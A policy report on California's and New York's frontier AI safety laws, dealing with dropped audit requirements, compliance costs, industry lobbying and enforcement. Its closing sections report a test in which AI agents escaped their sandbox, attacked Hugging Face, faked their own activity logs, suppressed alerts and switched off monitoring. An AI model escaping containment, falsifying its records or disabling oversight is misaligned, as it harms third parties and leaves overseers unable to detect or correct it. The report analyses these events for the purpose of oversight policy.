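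The independence rules bar an auditor from taking on an audit if a financial, business or employment relationship would reasonably be expected to impair its objectivity. A reasonable fee from the audited company does not count as such a relationship. Auditors can't evaluate their own work, and anyone who had significant responsibility at the company for the subject of the audit can't join the audit team for 12 months after leaving. The auditor's staff can't seek or accept a job with the company during the audit.

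An earlier version, as the Senate Judiciary Committee described it in July 2025, would have made auditors wait 12 months after an audit before accepting a job with the company. Under the final act, an auditor could sign a favourable report and start negotiating for a job with the developer days later. The agency may adopt additional professional standards, so it could restore the waiting period.

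The act treats licensed accountants separately. They count as meeting its independence rules if they follow the professional standards that already bind them, including the AICPA's code of conduct and attestation standards. Following those standards also satisfies the act's rules on reports, provided the report covers the required subjects. The state accountancy board investigates complaints against them. This gives the registry a group of auditors with tested rules and an existing disciplinary body, but those rules were not written for frontier AI, and a respected accounting firm could still lack the expertise to judge a safety test.

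The registry's fees could also discourage some auditors. The Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025) reported the agency's estimate that an earlier version of the bill would cost it $5 million to $10 million a year. The final act limits registration fees to the reasonable cost of running the scheme. If 20 auditors had to cover the lower estimate, each would owe $250,000 a year, which would be much harder for a research group to pay than for a global accounting firm. The agency can charge less if the state pays part of the cost.

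### The voluntary scheme under SB 813

SB 813 deals more directly with whether auditors are qualified and independent. The enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) defines an independent verification organization as an auditor that the agency has designated for its demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks and identifying methods and measures for assessing them. The agency must publish the application requirements and criteria by January 1, 2028. It must consider an applicant's technical staff, its freedom from the assessed company's control and how it manages conflicts of interest. The organization may accept market-rate payment from the company it assesses, but not payment that depends on the findings.

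The act states that developers do not have to hire one of these organisations or undergo an audit. A developer might still choose to be audited, because a court may treat an audit as relevant but not conclusive evidence in a claim that an AI system caused harm. The first version of the bill offered a much stronger incentive. The digests in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show that a developer whose system had a certificate would have been presumed to have taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise.

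The bill also lost the part that dealt most directly with missing standards. The summer 2026 version would have created a state commission to write minimum standards for compliance with state law and advanced standards for systems that went well beyond it. CalChamber objected that seven commissioners could not have the expertise to set standards for fields as different as health care and transport, and pointed out that established standards bodies bring together thousands of experts over many years. The bill's author agreed to let legislative leaders choose two of the members, but legislators removed the commission before the final vote. The enacted version has the agency convene working groups, which must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, to help identify standards and report to the legislature.

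CalChamber had a point about expertise, but the objections to California's proposals are hard to satisfy together. Its representative told legislators that a registry without clear standards would "promote inconsistent or questionable audit quality", according to Citizen Portal, a site that summarises public hearings. CalChamber then opposed creating the commission that would have set the standards, unless legislators amended the proposal. The Business Software Alliance, which in 2025 had complained that auditors lacked a framework for professional conduct, opposed both final bills. According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), it argued that California would be creating its own regime while national and international standards were still developing. A company that operates in many states has good reason to want a common standard, but nobody had offered a date by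 which one would be ready.

The two acts therefore do more to address the shortage of trustworthy auditors than the shortage of standards. They establish who may do certain audits, how auditors should behave and how the state might recognise the better ones, but they don't specify how much biological testing is enough or what result should stop a release.

### Does California now require a frontier audit?

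According to the July 2026 committee analysis, California had not yet enacted any requirement for an independent AI audit. On September 10, Newsom signed SB 1119, which requires independent child safety audits for operators of companion chatbots, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation*. The July version of the bill directed the Attorney General to write professional standards for the auditors. Legislators were thus willing to require audits of chatbots used by children before officials had set the standards, but were not willing to do so for catastrophic risk.

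The registry could still apply to voluntary frontier audits. Earlier versions of AB 1405 covered only audits that a state statute required. The final definition covers audits of controls that are necessary for compliance with state law, and SB 53 requires large frontier developers to comply with their own frameworks. A developer that wanted an outside audit of its compliance with its framework in 2029 would therefore probably need a registered auditor. It is less clear whether the registry covers audits under the Illinois law. Those audits may examine the same controls, but AB 1405 does not specify whether "state law" includes another state's law, and it protects some audits that other statutes already require.

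Nine days after signing the two bills, Newsom issued an executive order to speed up their implementation. Mondaq reports that the agency must now publish the criteria for independent verification organizations by May 1, 2027, eight months early. Mondaq gives two different dates for when the registry will open, May 1 and December 1, 2027, but either would be more than a year ahead of the statutory date. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a policy research group, told MLex (2026) that 2027 would be "the year of the AI audit" and that California was building the infrastructure for future audit requirements.

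The order also told the agency to consult national experts and send the governor recommendations by November 16, 2026. The subjects included whether independent verification organizations should work on site at frontier developers, and whether they should verify the developers' safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments. Verifying those documents would go further than the audit California's legislators had removed from SB 53 a year earlier.

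## How much did cost and industry opposition matter?

In California, industry opposition probably mattered more than cost. An Assembly committee later listed the removal of SB 53's audit requirement among the concessions to the bill's opponents, while the bill's fiscal analysis did not estimate the cost of audits. A rough calculation suggests that the fee would have been small for most companies the final law covers. It is unclear which opponent asked for the deletion, or whether the governor's office did. The reasons are even less clear in New York, where reports from June 2025 mention worries about cost without identifying who had them.

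### What might an audit have cost a developer?

The developer would have paid for the audit under all of these bills. No frontier AI law has yet required a company to complete one, so these audits have no established price.

Two hypothetical audits illustrate the possible scale of fees. Six auditors working for three months at $250 an hour would bill about 3,000 hours, for a fee of $750,000. Twelve auditors working for six months at $500 an hour would bill 12,000 hours, for a fee of $6 million. The second case allows for a much more thorough audit and for the higher rates that scarce specialists could charge.

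| Developer's yearly revenue | Fee of $750,000 | Fee of $6 million |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million (SB 53's threshold in July 2025) | 0.75% | 6% |
| $500 million (the threshold in the final law) | 0.15% | 1.2% |
| $20 billion (a hypothetical leading laboratory) | 0.004% | 0.03% |

Revenue is an imperfect measure, because a company with $500 million in sales may still be losing money. But according to the floor analysis of the September 2 text, Wiener said that developers above the computing threshold were spending hundreds of millions of dollars to train their most advanced models. If a training run cost $300 million, the higher audit fee would add 2 per cent.

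The fee would have been hardest on companies with revenue between $100 million and $500 million, which the July version of SB 53 covered. For a company at the bottom of that range, it would have been 6 per cent of revenue, a serious expense. But legislators exempted all of these companies in the same amendment that removed the audit. The Assembly Appropriations Committee's *Preliminary Results* (2025) records that the committee passed the bill on August 29 "as amended to strike the third-party audit requirement" and to raise the revenue threshold to $500 million. If the committee had been worried about the cost to smaller developers, it could have raised the threshold and kept the audit.

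Ronak Daylami of CalChamber, the main industry witness, also explicitly set cost aside when she criticised the audit in July.

### The costs that a fee leaves out

An audit also takes up the time of the company's staff. They have to find the test logs, explain them, sit for interviews and respond to the draft report. If ten engineers and lawyers each spent two months on this, and each cost the company $600,000 a year in pay and overheads, the total would be $1 million, which is more than the lower of the two fees. The same few people may also be preparing the next model for release.

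Delaying a release could cost a developer much more than the audit itself. A product that earns $1 billion a year brings in about $19 million a week, so one lost week of sales would cost three times as much as the higher fee. The June 2024 version of SB 1047 required an auditor's certificate before release, so delay would have been a strong objection to it. The objection was weak against SB 53, because its auditor would have reviewed the previous year and could not have stopped a launch.

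Companies also had reason to worry about their secrets. An auditor would have read unpublished test results and might have learned how a model's safeguards work, which could help a competitor or an attacker. According to the floor analysis of the September 5 text, CalChamber, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) raised a similar concern in their September letter about the risk summaries that developers would have to send to the state's Office of Emergency Services, warning that criminals or foreign adversaries might obtain them. An auditor would have seen more than those summaries contain. A legislature can reduce this risk but not eliminate it, for example by having auditors read the most sensitive files on the company's premises.

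Some developers probably disliked the audit more than its price would suggest because an auditor might find problems, though no company said so publicly. Under SB 53's July text, the Attorney General would have received a summary of each audit, and fines could have reached $10 million. A lawyer suing a company after an accident would also want to see an auditor's report that it had broken its own safety rules. A company that expected to comply fully would have had less to fear, but even a careful company may not know about every missed test.

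### What would it have cost the state?

The Appropriations Committee's official concern is cost to the state. Its chair, Buffy Wicks, opened the August 29 hearing by saying that California still faced "an enormous amount of budget constraints" and that members had kept this in mind as they reviewed 261 bills. When she reached SB 53, she read out the two amendments without giving a reason for either, according to CalMatters' transcript of the hearing, *Assembly Standing Committee on Appropriations* (2025).

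The state's costs are unlikely to explain the deletion of the audit requirement, judging by the Assembly Committee on Appropriations' August 20 analysis. The analysis included the Department of Justice's estimate of about $2 million a year but gave no separate figure for audits. The department said it could not absorb the expense, but audit summaries would have added little to it and would not have arrived until 2030.

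CalCompute, the plan for a public computing cluster, had a much clearer cost. The Government Operations Agency expected to spend $2.5 million on planning alone, and the University of California might have had to pay to run the cluster afterwards. Yet the committee kept CalCompute and removed the audit, possibly because the CalCompute provisions would take effect only if the legislature later funded them, so the state could avoid the expense without deleting them.

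Removing the audit requirement did not clearly make the bill cheaper for the state. The floor analysis of the September 2 text, which no longer had the audit, repeats the earlier estimate for the Department of Justice, including the eight new staff, though the old figures may just have been copied. Three days later, legislators moved much of the work to the Office of Emergency Services, and the new estimate for that office alone was again in the low millions of dollars a year. The Department of Technology would need perhaps hundreds of thousands more, and the Department of Justice would still have enforcement costs.

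The committee had no general objection to audits. On the same day, it approved another of Wiener's bills, on companies that manage prescription drug benefits, with amendments that added financial audits. Accountants have done financial audits for generations, so a legislator could support them and still consistently think AI audits are premature. But the committee didn't explain why it treated the two kinds of audit differently.

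### Who objected to the audit?

CalChamber's objection in July is the clearest one on the public record. Most of the other companies and associations took positions on SB 53 as a whole, or on other parts of it:

| Who | When | Position on SB 53 | What they said about the audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| CalChamber | July 16, 2025 | Opposed unless amended | Its members were heavily concerned, and an auditing industry would not make anyone safer |
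| OpenAI | August 11 | Asked the governor to accept compliance with other rules instead | Nothing in the published request |
| CalChamber, TechNet and CCIA | September, after the deletion | Opposed unless amended | Nothing in the printed passages |
| Chamber of Progress | Undated letter, printed in September | Opposed | Nothing in the printed letter |
| Anthropic | September, after the deletion | In favour | Nothing in the printed letter |
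| Google and Meta | September 11 hearing | Did not testify | Nothing |

The timing of the letters partly explains this silence. The audit was in the bill only from mid-July until August 29. The three associations mention an earlier letter of July 12, four days before the committee added the audit, and they sent their September letter after it was removed. They would have had little reason to discuss it in either letter. Letters from the six weeks in between could show who fought the audit, but the September floor analyses don't print any that clearly date from then.

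The Chamber of Progress letter is little help for a similar reason. In it, the group objects to a threshold of $100 million in computing costs, which was in SB 1047 but not in the July version of SB 53, so it may have worked from an old draft. It also objects to the "impractical level of detailed planning" the bill required and to the risk that published reports would expose business secrets. Both of these objections could apply to an audit, but the group doesn't connect them to one.

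People were criticizing AI auditing in general before the bill had an audit requirement. In March 2025, commenters on the draft report of Newsom's working group said that the field was immature, that evaluation standards were missing, and that evaluators had difficulty getting access to models. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted a summary of these comments in July but did not identify the commenters. These objections led the committee to delay the audits until 2030, so at least some critics had won a concession before the requirement went into the bill.

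On August 11, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, asked Newsom to treat a frontier developer as compliant with California's requirements if it signed the European Union's code of practice for AI models or a safety agreement with a federal agency. *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*, an early September 2025 article in Transformer, a news site that covers AI policy, quoted the request and noted that most frontier companies except Meta had already signed the European code. The request didn't mention the audit, but if California had agreed to it, most of the companies covered by the bill could presumably have avoided the state audit. Legislators removed the audit for everyone eighteen days after Lehane's request. The timing is consistent with the request having contributed to the removal, but doesn't establish that it did.

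Anthropic supported the final bill. In its letter, it favored disclosure requirements over the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047 and said developers would be publicly accountable for the commitments in their safety frameworks. It didn't say whether it had wanted to keep the audit. Anthropic had some influence on the bill's details, since the privacy committee cited the company's own transparency proposal when it chose the original $100 million revenue threshold. But there is no similar evidence that Anthropic influenced the audit's removal, and by June 2026 the company was calling for mandatory third-party testing.

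Google and Meta said little publicly about SB 53. At the September 11 hearing, Diane Dixon, the committee's vice chair, asked why "the large platforms" were not taking a position. Wiener replied, "I can't speak for them", according to CalMatters. Large companies often leave public opposition to trade associations, so their silence does not mean they were content with the bill.

Venture investors had been much more vocal the year before. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm, and Y Combinator, which funds start-ups, campaigned against SB 1047. Transformer reported that they and the trade groups had warned that the bill's liability rules would stifle small companies and, misleadingly, that developers could go to jail if others misused their products. These complaints were about liability, so they are weak evidence of whether investors would have opposed an audit that applied only to large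 developers.

### Private lobbying and campaign money

Companies did more of their lobbying in private in 2025. Transformer reported, apparently based on accounts from people involved, that the companies were making their case against SB 53 mostly in Wiener's office. They argued that the bill would create needless paperwork, reveal trade secrets and add to a patchwork of state laws. The first two arguments would apply strongly to a yearly outside audit. If someone made the decisive case against the audit in August, it was probably in a private meeting, which would explain why the public letters are so uninformative.

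The industry was also spending on political influence that summer. Transformer cited a mid-August Politico report that OpenAI had hired more than half a dozen lobbyists with Democratic ties over the previous year. Two new super PACs appeared at about the same time. These committees can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. Meta set up one for California. Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman backed the other, Leading the Future.

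Transformer described both groups as efforts to discourage AI regulation and noted that they began before the August 29 amendments. The groups could have worried legislators facing elections, but the article gives no spending figures for either and does not connect them with the audit requirement specifically. A legislator who feared them would have had reason to weaken or oppose the whole bill, so their existence can't explain why legislators removed the audit requirement but kept the duty to publish a safety framework.

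The governor had his own reasons to stay on good terms with the technology industry. Jim Steyer, head of the advocacy group Common Sense Media, told the Sacramento Bee that Newsom "needs money from the tech industry", a remark Transformer repeated. Steyer's group supported SB 53, and his comment is a supporter's view of Newsom's motives, not evidence of what the governor's staff asked for.

### Who wanted the deletion in California?

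The privacy committee's September analysis is the best evidence that the deletion was a concession. It lists the deletion first among the changes made to address opposition concerns, but does not identify who received the concession.

The trade associations are obvious candidates for having prompted the deletion, because CalChamber had attacked the audit directly and TechNet and CCIA were in the same coalition. But the August 29 amendment that removed the audit also raised the revenue threshold, and in September the same three associations complained that the bill exempted powerful models built by companies with less than $500 million in revenue. They argued that the law should be based on a model's risk, not its developer's size. They may have wanted the audit gone and disliked the new threshold, or the committee may have been responding to someone else, such as investors in smaller AI companies.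 If the deletion was meant to win the associations over, it didn't work, because they continued to oppose the bill.

Removing the audit requirement may have helped more with Governor Newsom, whose support Wiener needed after the veto of SB 1047. After the amendments, Dean Ball, a prominent critic of SB 1047 who had recently left a job as a White House AI adviser, told Transformer he was about 75 per cent confident that Newsom would sign the bill by the end of September. Newsom signed it on September 29. Ball gave no estimate for the version with audits, so his forecast does not show how much removing them helped.

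The direct evidence that the governor's office asked for the audit's removal is weaker than it first appears. The negotiations that Wiener and Adam Billen of Encode described at the September 11 hearing produced the later floor amendments, but the Appropriations Committee had already removed the audit before those amendments. The talks could well have started in August and covered the audit too, but neither man said so.

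Wiener's own priorities probably made the change easier. He had never argued for the audit in public, while he regularly defended the transparency rules, the whistleblower protections and CalCompute. He may not have initiated the deletion himself, since the committee's list of results describes the changes to four of his other bills that day as "author's amendments" but describes SB 53 as passing "as amended". This is weak evidence, because the list also uses "as amended" for a clause that would make his transit tax bill take effect at once, which he might well have wanted. An author can also agree to a change that a committee formally makes.

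Most likely, opponents raised the audit privately in August, and the risk of a second veto made Wiener and legislative leaders willing to give up a provision to which he had little attachment. The documents provide evidence of the opposition, the earlier veto and the negotiations with the administration, but their link to the audit's removal is an inference. A single letter or email from August could overturn it, for example by showing that Wiener's office offered the deletion before anyone demanded it.

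### New York had less visible opposition

The New York sponsors removed their audit requirement on about June 9, 2025, before much of the pressure described above began. The super PACs launched in August, and OpenAI's letter concerned California. The main evidence of opposition is MultiState's June report of concerns about costs and effectiveness, which it did not attribute to anyone. These concerns presumably came from developers or their representatives, since developers would have paid for the audits.

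Cost was a more reasonable objection in New York than in California. The original RAISE Act had no revenue threshold and gave developers 90 days to arrange an audit, so a well-funded company with few sales could have had to pay the full fee almost at once. But such a company would have spent more than $100 million on computing, and even a $6 million audit would have been less than 6 per cent of that. The sponsors could also have set a later start date, as California's legislators did the following month. With the June 12 deadline so close, deleting the clause may have been quicker than rewriting it. There is no direct evidence that Hochul was threatening a veto at that point.

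Claims about industry influence in New York mostly concern the later negotiations. When Hochul signed the bill in December, six months after the audit clause was removed, Gounardes complained that technology companies and venture investors had tried to write the state's AI rules themselves, according to Route Fifty. The same article reports that California changed SB 53 significantly at the request of AI developers, but it doesn't specify which changes they requested.

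The removal of California's audit requirement made it harder to restore one in New York. Hochul based her opening offer on SB 53, which no longer required audits, so the New York sponsors had to bargain for every provision that went further. Bores said that some in the industry had tried to present SB 53 as "the ceiling on AI safety". If California had enacted its audit requirement, Hochul's opening offer would probably have included one too, and opponents would have had to ask for its removal.

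## Can the laws be enforced without audits?

California and New York can fine a developer that breaks its safety promises, but without an audit they have few ways to find out that it has. Someone else has to notice first, such as an employee, a victim or an outsider who compares the company's documents. A watchdog group made the best-known allegation of a breach in SB 53's first year after reading what the company had published. The best-known safety failure came to light because the company under attack detected it. New York's law doesn't apply until January 2027, so it has no record yet.

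### The charge that self-reporting has no teeth

Critics say that the company writes its own promises, decides whether it kept them and reports the result. Transformer made this argument days after legislators removed the audit requirement from SB 53, writing that enforcement had become more "trust" than "verify" and that catching a violation would depend almost entirely on someone inside the company choosing to speak up.

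In *The RAISE Act Still Lacks A Meaningful Third-Party Assessment Regime*, AI governance researcher Josephine Schwab argues that New York's amended act rewards developers for writing frameworks that are hard to break, because it penalises them for breaking their own. She says a company could therefore comply fully by promising little, without making anyone safer.

A compliance audit would show whether a company kept its commitments, but not whether those commitments were adequate, so Schwab also wants assessors to repeat the company's tests, try to break its safeguards and evaluate the framework itself.

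She supports her case with failures in other industries. US aviation regulators let Boeing employees do much of the certification of the 737 MAX, and 346 people died in two crashes. Her example of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, is weaker support for audits because Enron had an outside auditor, Arthur Andersen, which also earned consulting fees from it.

### The case for the laws as they stand

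Scott Wiener still defends SB 53. In an interview for KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, published after the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, he called the law "meaningful and impactful" but said the work was not finished.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) gives developers reasons to be honest. Before 2026, a company that ignored its own safety framework risked little beyond criticism. Now it risks a fine for ignoring the framework and another if it misleads the public about doing so. The law's good-faith exception covers false statements but not a failure to follow the framework, so a company that honestly misread its own framework could still be fined.

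Employees who report a violation also have some protection. Published safety policies can be useful in court even when the state takes no action. Transformer noted that judges and juries could use them after an accident to decide what counts as reasonable care. A developer would struggle to defend itself if it had skipped a test that it promised to run and that all its competitors ran.

Enforcement without audits works only if somebody finds out about the violation. That is reasonable to assume when hundreds of employees know about a breach, but less so when three people quietly agreed to drop a test.

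### What each provision could catch

California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, depending on its severity, and nobody else can sue for these fines. In New York the maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The main provisions differ in who has to notice a problem before anyone can enforce them:

| Provision | What it could reveal | Who would have to notice | Consequence |
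|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a framework and transparency reports | A missing or incomplete document | Anyone who reads the company's website | Fine |
| Follow the framework | A promised step that the company skipped or changed | Staff, or an outsider who finds a contradiction in the published documents | Fine |
| Make no materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or compliance | A public claim that the company's records contradict | Someone who knows what the records contain | Fine |
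| Report critical safety incidents | Certain deaths and injuries, catastrophic damage, or some cases of a model deceiving its developer | Usually the developer | Fine |
| Send the state summaries of risks from internal use | Dangers the company has found in models that its own staff use | The company, then the officials who read the summary | Fine |
| Protect employees who report problems | Anything the employee knows | The employee | A lawsuit by the employee in California; New York relies on its general labour law |

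California's SB 53 sets fines only for large frontier developers. A smaller developer that lies about catastrophic risk violates the act but faces no fine under it.

California gives developers 15 days to report an incident after discovering it, so a company that monitors its models poorly may have less to report than a careful one. The public can also report incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services, but seldom knows what happens inside AI companies.

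The summaries about internal use have a similar weakness. California requires developers to summarize "any assessment" they make, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose, but it doesn't specify what an assessment must involve. Arnold and Llerena (2026) warn in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that reporting rules like this can encourage companies to assess their models less often or less thoroughly. The summaries are confidential, so outside experts can't point out what is missing.

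SB 53's whistleblower section covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may go to the attorney general if they have reasonable cause to believe the company has broken the act or poses a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk. Other employees can rely on an older California law that protects people who report legal violations. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel, give monthly updates to the person who complained and, in most cases, share the complaints with officers and directors every quarter.

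If the company retaliates, a covered employee has to show that the report contributed to the retaliation. The company must then meet a demanding standard, proving by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way anyway. The employee can also recover legal fees, but these protections help only after the employee has risked a career by reporting.

The fines are small for these companies. In the earlier example, a product earning $1 billion a year brought in about $19 million a week. Suppose its developer skipped a test to launch a week sooner, and a court found three violations: the skipped test, a false statement about it and a noncompliant transparency report. The maximum fine in California would be $3 million. If the company thought it had a one-in-ten chance of getting caught, the expected fine would be $300,000. Bad publicity might cost it far more. An audit would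 raise the chance of discovery but not the fine, so a legislature that wanted to deter a rich developer might need both audits and larger fines.

### A skipped test, with and without an auditor

Suppose the hypothetical company is behind schedule and releases a model without the ten days of testing by outside biologists that it had promised.

If the company admits in its transparency report that no outside evaluators were involved, anyone who also reads the framework can see the breach. If it omits the subject, which the report must cover, a careful reader can see that the report is incomplete. But it might write that "outside experts contributed to our assessment" when the only contribution was an afternoon's advice from one biologist. That could well be misleading, but readers couldn't tell from the report alone.

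The incident rules would not help, because skipping the test has not hurt anybody. The summaries sent to the state cover risks from internal use, so they do not have to mention a test the company had planned to run before a public release.

The attorney general would then have to hear about it from someone who knows. The head of biological testing would probably count as a protected employee, and she could use the internal channel or write to the attorney general. The biologists might also know if the company had cancelled their booking, but as contractors they wouldn't have the act's whistleblower protections. If nobody speaks, the attorney general has no particular reason to ask for the test records, and SB 53 doesn't require the company to keep them. Its only record-keeping rule requires a developer to retain for five years any information it removes from published documents.

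An auditor would ask for the test records, and the company would find it hard to explain if they were missing. The auditor would also routinely interview the head of testing, who would have to answer questions honestly, which takes less courage than starting a complaint. The company's lawyers might not have approved the vague sentence about outside experts if they had known that an auditor would compare the transparency report with the records.

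Under SB 53's July 2025 text, the attorney general would probably have needed to demand the details, because the auditor would have sent only a short summary.

The finding could still arrive late. If the company released the model in February and the auditor reviewed the whole calendar year, the report might not appear until the following spring, after the public had used the untested model for more than a year.

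If the model helped someone cause harm in the meantime, the victims' lawyers could demand the company's records even without an audit law. They would then find that the company never ran the test it had publicly promised, and they could use that promise to help show what the company should have done.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 less than six weeks after the law took effect. The complaint concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model released in early February 2026. It was the first model OpenAI had rated "high" for cybersecurity risk under its Preparedness Framework.

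*OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that The Midas Project said the framework required special safeguards for any model with that rating, to stop it from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The group said OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before the release.

OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It said the safeguards were necessary only if a model with high cyber risk could also work independently over long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability. The company conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified it in the safety report published with the model. It acknowledged that it had no definitive test of long-range autonomy, so it had relied on substitute tests and the judgment of its own experts.

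Nathan Calvin of Encode, one of SB 53's sponsors, said the wording didn't look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release, and its founder, Tyler Johnston, called the alleged violation embarrassing "given how low the floor SB 53 sets". The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation, and there seems to have been no public decision on the complaint.

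The disclosure rules partly worked in this case. Outsiders compared two public documents and raised a specific objection within days, without a leak or an accident. But they could not see the substitute tests or how OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group had assessed them. An auditor could have read both. SB 53's July 2025 text would also have required the auditor to flag any unclear wording, although not until 2030. An audit would have helped less with the scientific question, since an auditor would not have had a definitive test of autonomy either.

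### The official record so far

California does not appear to have fined anyone under SB 53 in 2026. Developers may be complying, the state may not have found the violations, or investigations may still be under way. In February, Attorney General Rob Bonta said he was building an AI accountability programme, according to Reuters' *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026). The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) says the department is also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with state law.

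The California Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) page *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* describes a state channel developers can use to send their incident reports and risk summaries. But the office does not have to start publishing its yearly count of incidents until January 2027, when the attorney general's yearly report on employee complaints also starts. Both will leave out the companies' names.

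Legislators know little more about whether companies are complying. "It's unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", Rebecca Bauer-Kahan told a hearing on August 10, according to Mission Local. She chairs the committee that added the audit requirement to the bill in July 2025. Her remark does not establish that any company broke the law, but an audit report would have given her at least some evidence about compliance.

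### How the Hugging Face incident came to light

On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI announced that its models were responsible. They had escaped from an isolated environment during an internal test of their hacking abilities.

Hugging Face had detected the attack and stopped it by itself. A letter from 15 state attorneys general (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026) cites press reports that OpenAI worked out its role only after Hugging Face had found the intrusion and told the FBI. The letter also cites people familiar with OpenAI's practices, who told Reuters that the company ran so many tests at once that staff sometimes struggled to keep up with the data. The critics had predicted that a failure would surface through harm or through insiders, and it took both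 for this much to become public.

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, told the August hearing that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under the state's law. A spokesperson for the office later said the law was not intended to require AI companies to report every cybersecurity incident.

Arnold and Llerena explain why the threshold is so hard to meet. California, New York and Illinois all define a critical safety incident using the same four categories. Three require actual harm, such as an injury. The fourth applies to a model that uses deceptive techniques against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if the deception occurs outside an evaluation designed to produce it and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

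A test of hacking ability is not necessarily designed to make a model deceive its developer, so KQED went too far in reporting that the law expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena think this condition was arguably met. They see the last condition as the biggest obstacle, because the attack caused limited financial harm and no injuries, and connecting it to a future catastrophe takes several steps.

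Even a compulsory report would have contained little. California requires a report to give the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of a model. The public would not have seen it. OpenAI's voluntary announcement was probably more informative.

OpenAI has since asked for a stronger law. Fortune (2026) reported its public request in August, and The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* noted that Anthropic and Meta had disclosed similar escapes soon after OpenAI did. Restoring the audit requirement would not by itself fix the reporting threshold, which a state could lower without requiring audits.

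### What METR and Redwood could examine

OpenAI let two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, review the incident, and they published their findings in late August. Mission Local reports that about 1,200 agents had found an unauthorised message board and about 700 had joined the attack. METR also found that agents had faked parts of their own activity logs. A short notice to the state would probably not have revealed these details, and OpenAI had no legal duty to allow the review that made them public.

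OpenAI set limits on the review. It covered 18 days, from June 26 to July 13, although the company acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May. At OpenAI's request, the reviewers agreed not to investigate how well its safeguards had worked, how far its security had failed or how effectively it had responded. Calvin said the researchers did a good job but that their report barely discussed OpenAI's organisational failures.

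A compliance audit would have concentrated on those subjects. SB 53 requires a developer's framework to cover the risks of using its models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. An auditor would have had to ask what OpenAI had promised about this and whether it had kept the promise. OpenAI could not have excluded that question from the audit, though it could still have picked the auditor under every clause that California and New York considered.

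### What investigators found afterwards

The other way to get the facts is an official investigation. In August, the 15 attorneys general demanded that OpenAI preserve its records. They relied on consumer protection and privacy laws because none of their states had a frontier AI law of this kind. The Alabama Attorney General's Office (2026) issued a subpoena three weeks later. California opened its own investigation in September and served a subpoena at the end of the month. According to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*, California's subpoena covered the attack on Hugging Face and other cybersecurity incidents and risks.

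California sued OpenAI on November 16, alleging that the company had acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27 (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026). No court has tested these claims, and the two numbers may reflect different dates or definitions. If the numbers are accurate, they support the critics' claim that a company's own disclosures can leave out a great deal. They also show that the state can obtain such information without an audit law, once a public scandal gives it a reason to ask.

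California's complaint says OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", along with blog posts and redacted messages, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*, which cites the news site CyberScoop. An OpenAI spokesperson told the Associated Press that the company had engaged constructively with the attorney general, and that the lawsuit singled it out for a problem every major AI laboratory had identified (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026).

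The suit reportedly relies on California's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, both much older than SB 53. The state could perhaps use SB 53 indirectly, because the Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful business practices as well as unfair and fraudulent ones. That law also lets a court order the company to change its conduct, a remedy SB 53 does not mention. Its fines are lower than SB 53's, at $2,500 per violation for each of the two defendants. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by each defendant, the fines would total $400,000, less than the maximum for one violation of SB 53. The total could be much higher if the court counted each misled customer as a violation.

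In part of the case, the state alleges that OpenAI's public promises about safety were deceptive. The defenders of disclosure were therefore right that such promises can matter in court. SB 53's role is less clear, because OpenAI had made public statements about safety long before the law required any.

### What a yearly audit would also miss

An audit requirement might not have produced any reports before the attack. SB 53's requirement would have started in 2030. SB 1047 would have required an audit in 2026, but the developer could have scheduled it for the autumn. If the RAISE Act had kept its original text when it was signed, the first report could have come as late as 2027. Calvin told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have let the state begin setting up mandatory audits. He also pointed to the developer's duty under that bill to take precautions against a loss of control. That is the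 better argument in this case, because the duty did not depend on when an audit took place.

The faked logs raise a harder problem. Auditors who rely on a developer's records usually worry that managers or staff might have altered them, but here the AI agents did it. According to the Associated Press, the complaint also cites OpenAI's October disclosure that agents used internally had been able to suppress alerts and switch off monitoring. An auditor who counted alerts and found none might have concluded that the controls were working. A law that only gives auditors access to documents would not prevent that mistake. They would need records that the models could not change, or would have to test the monitoring themselves.

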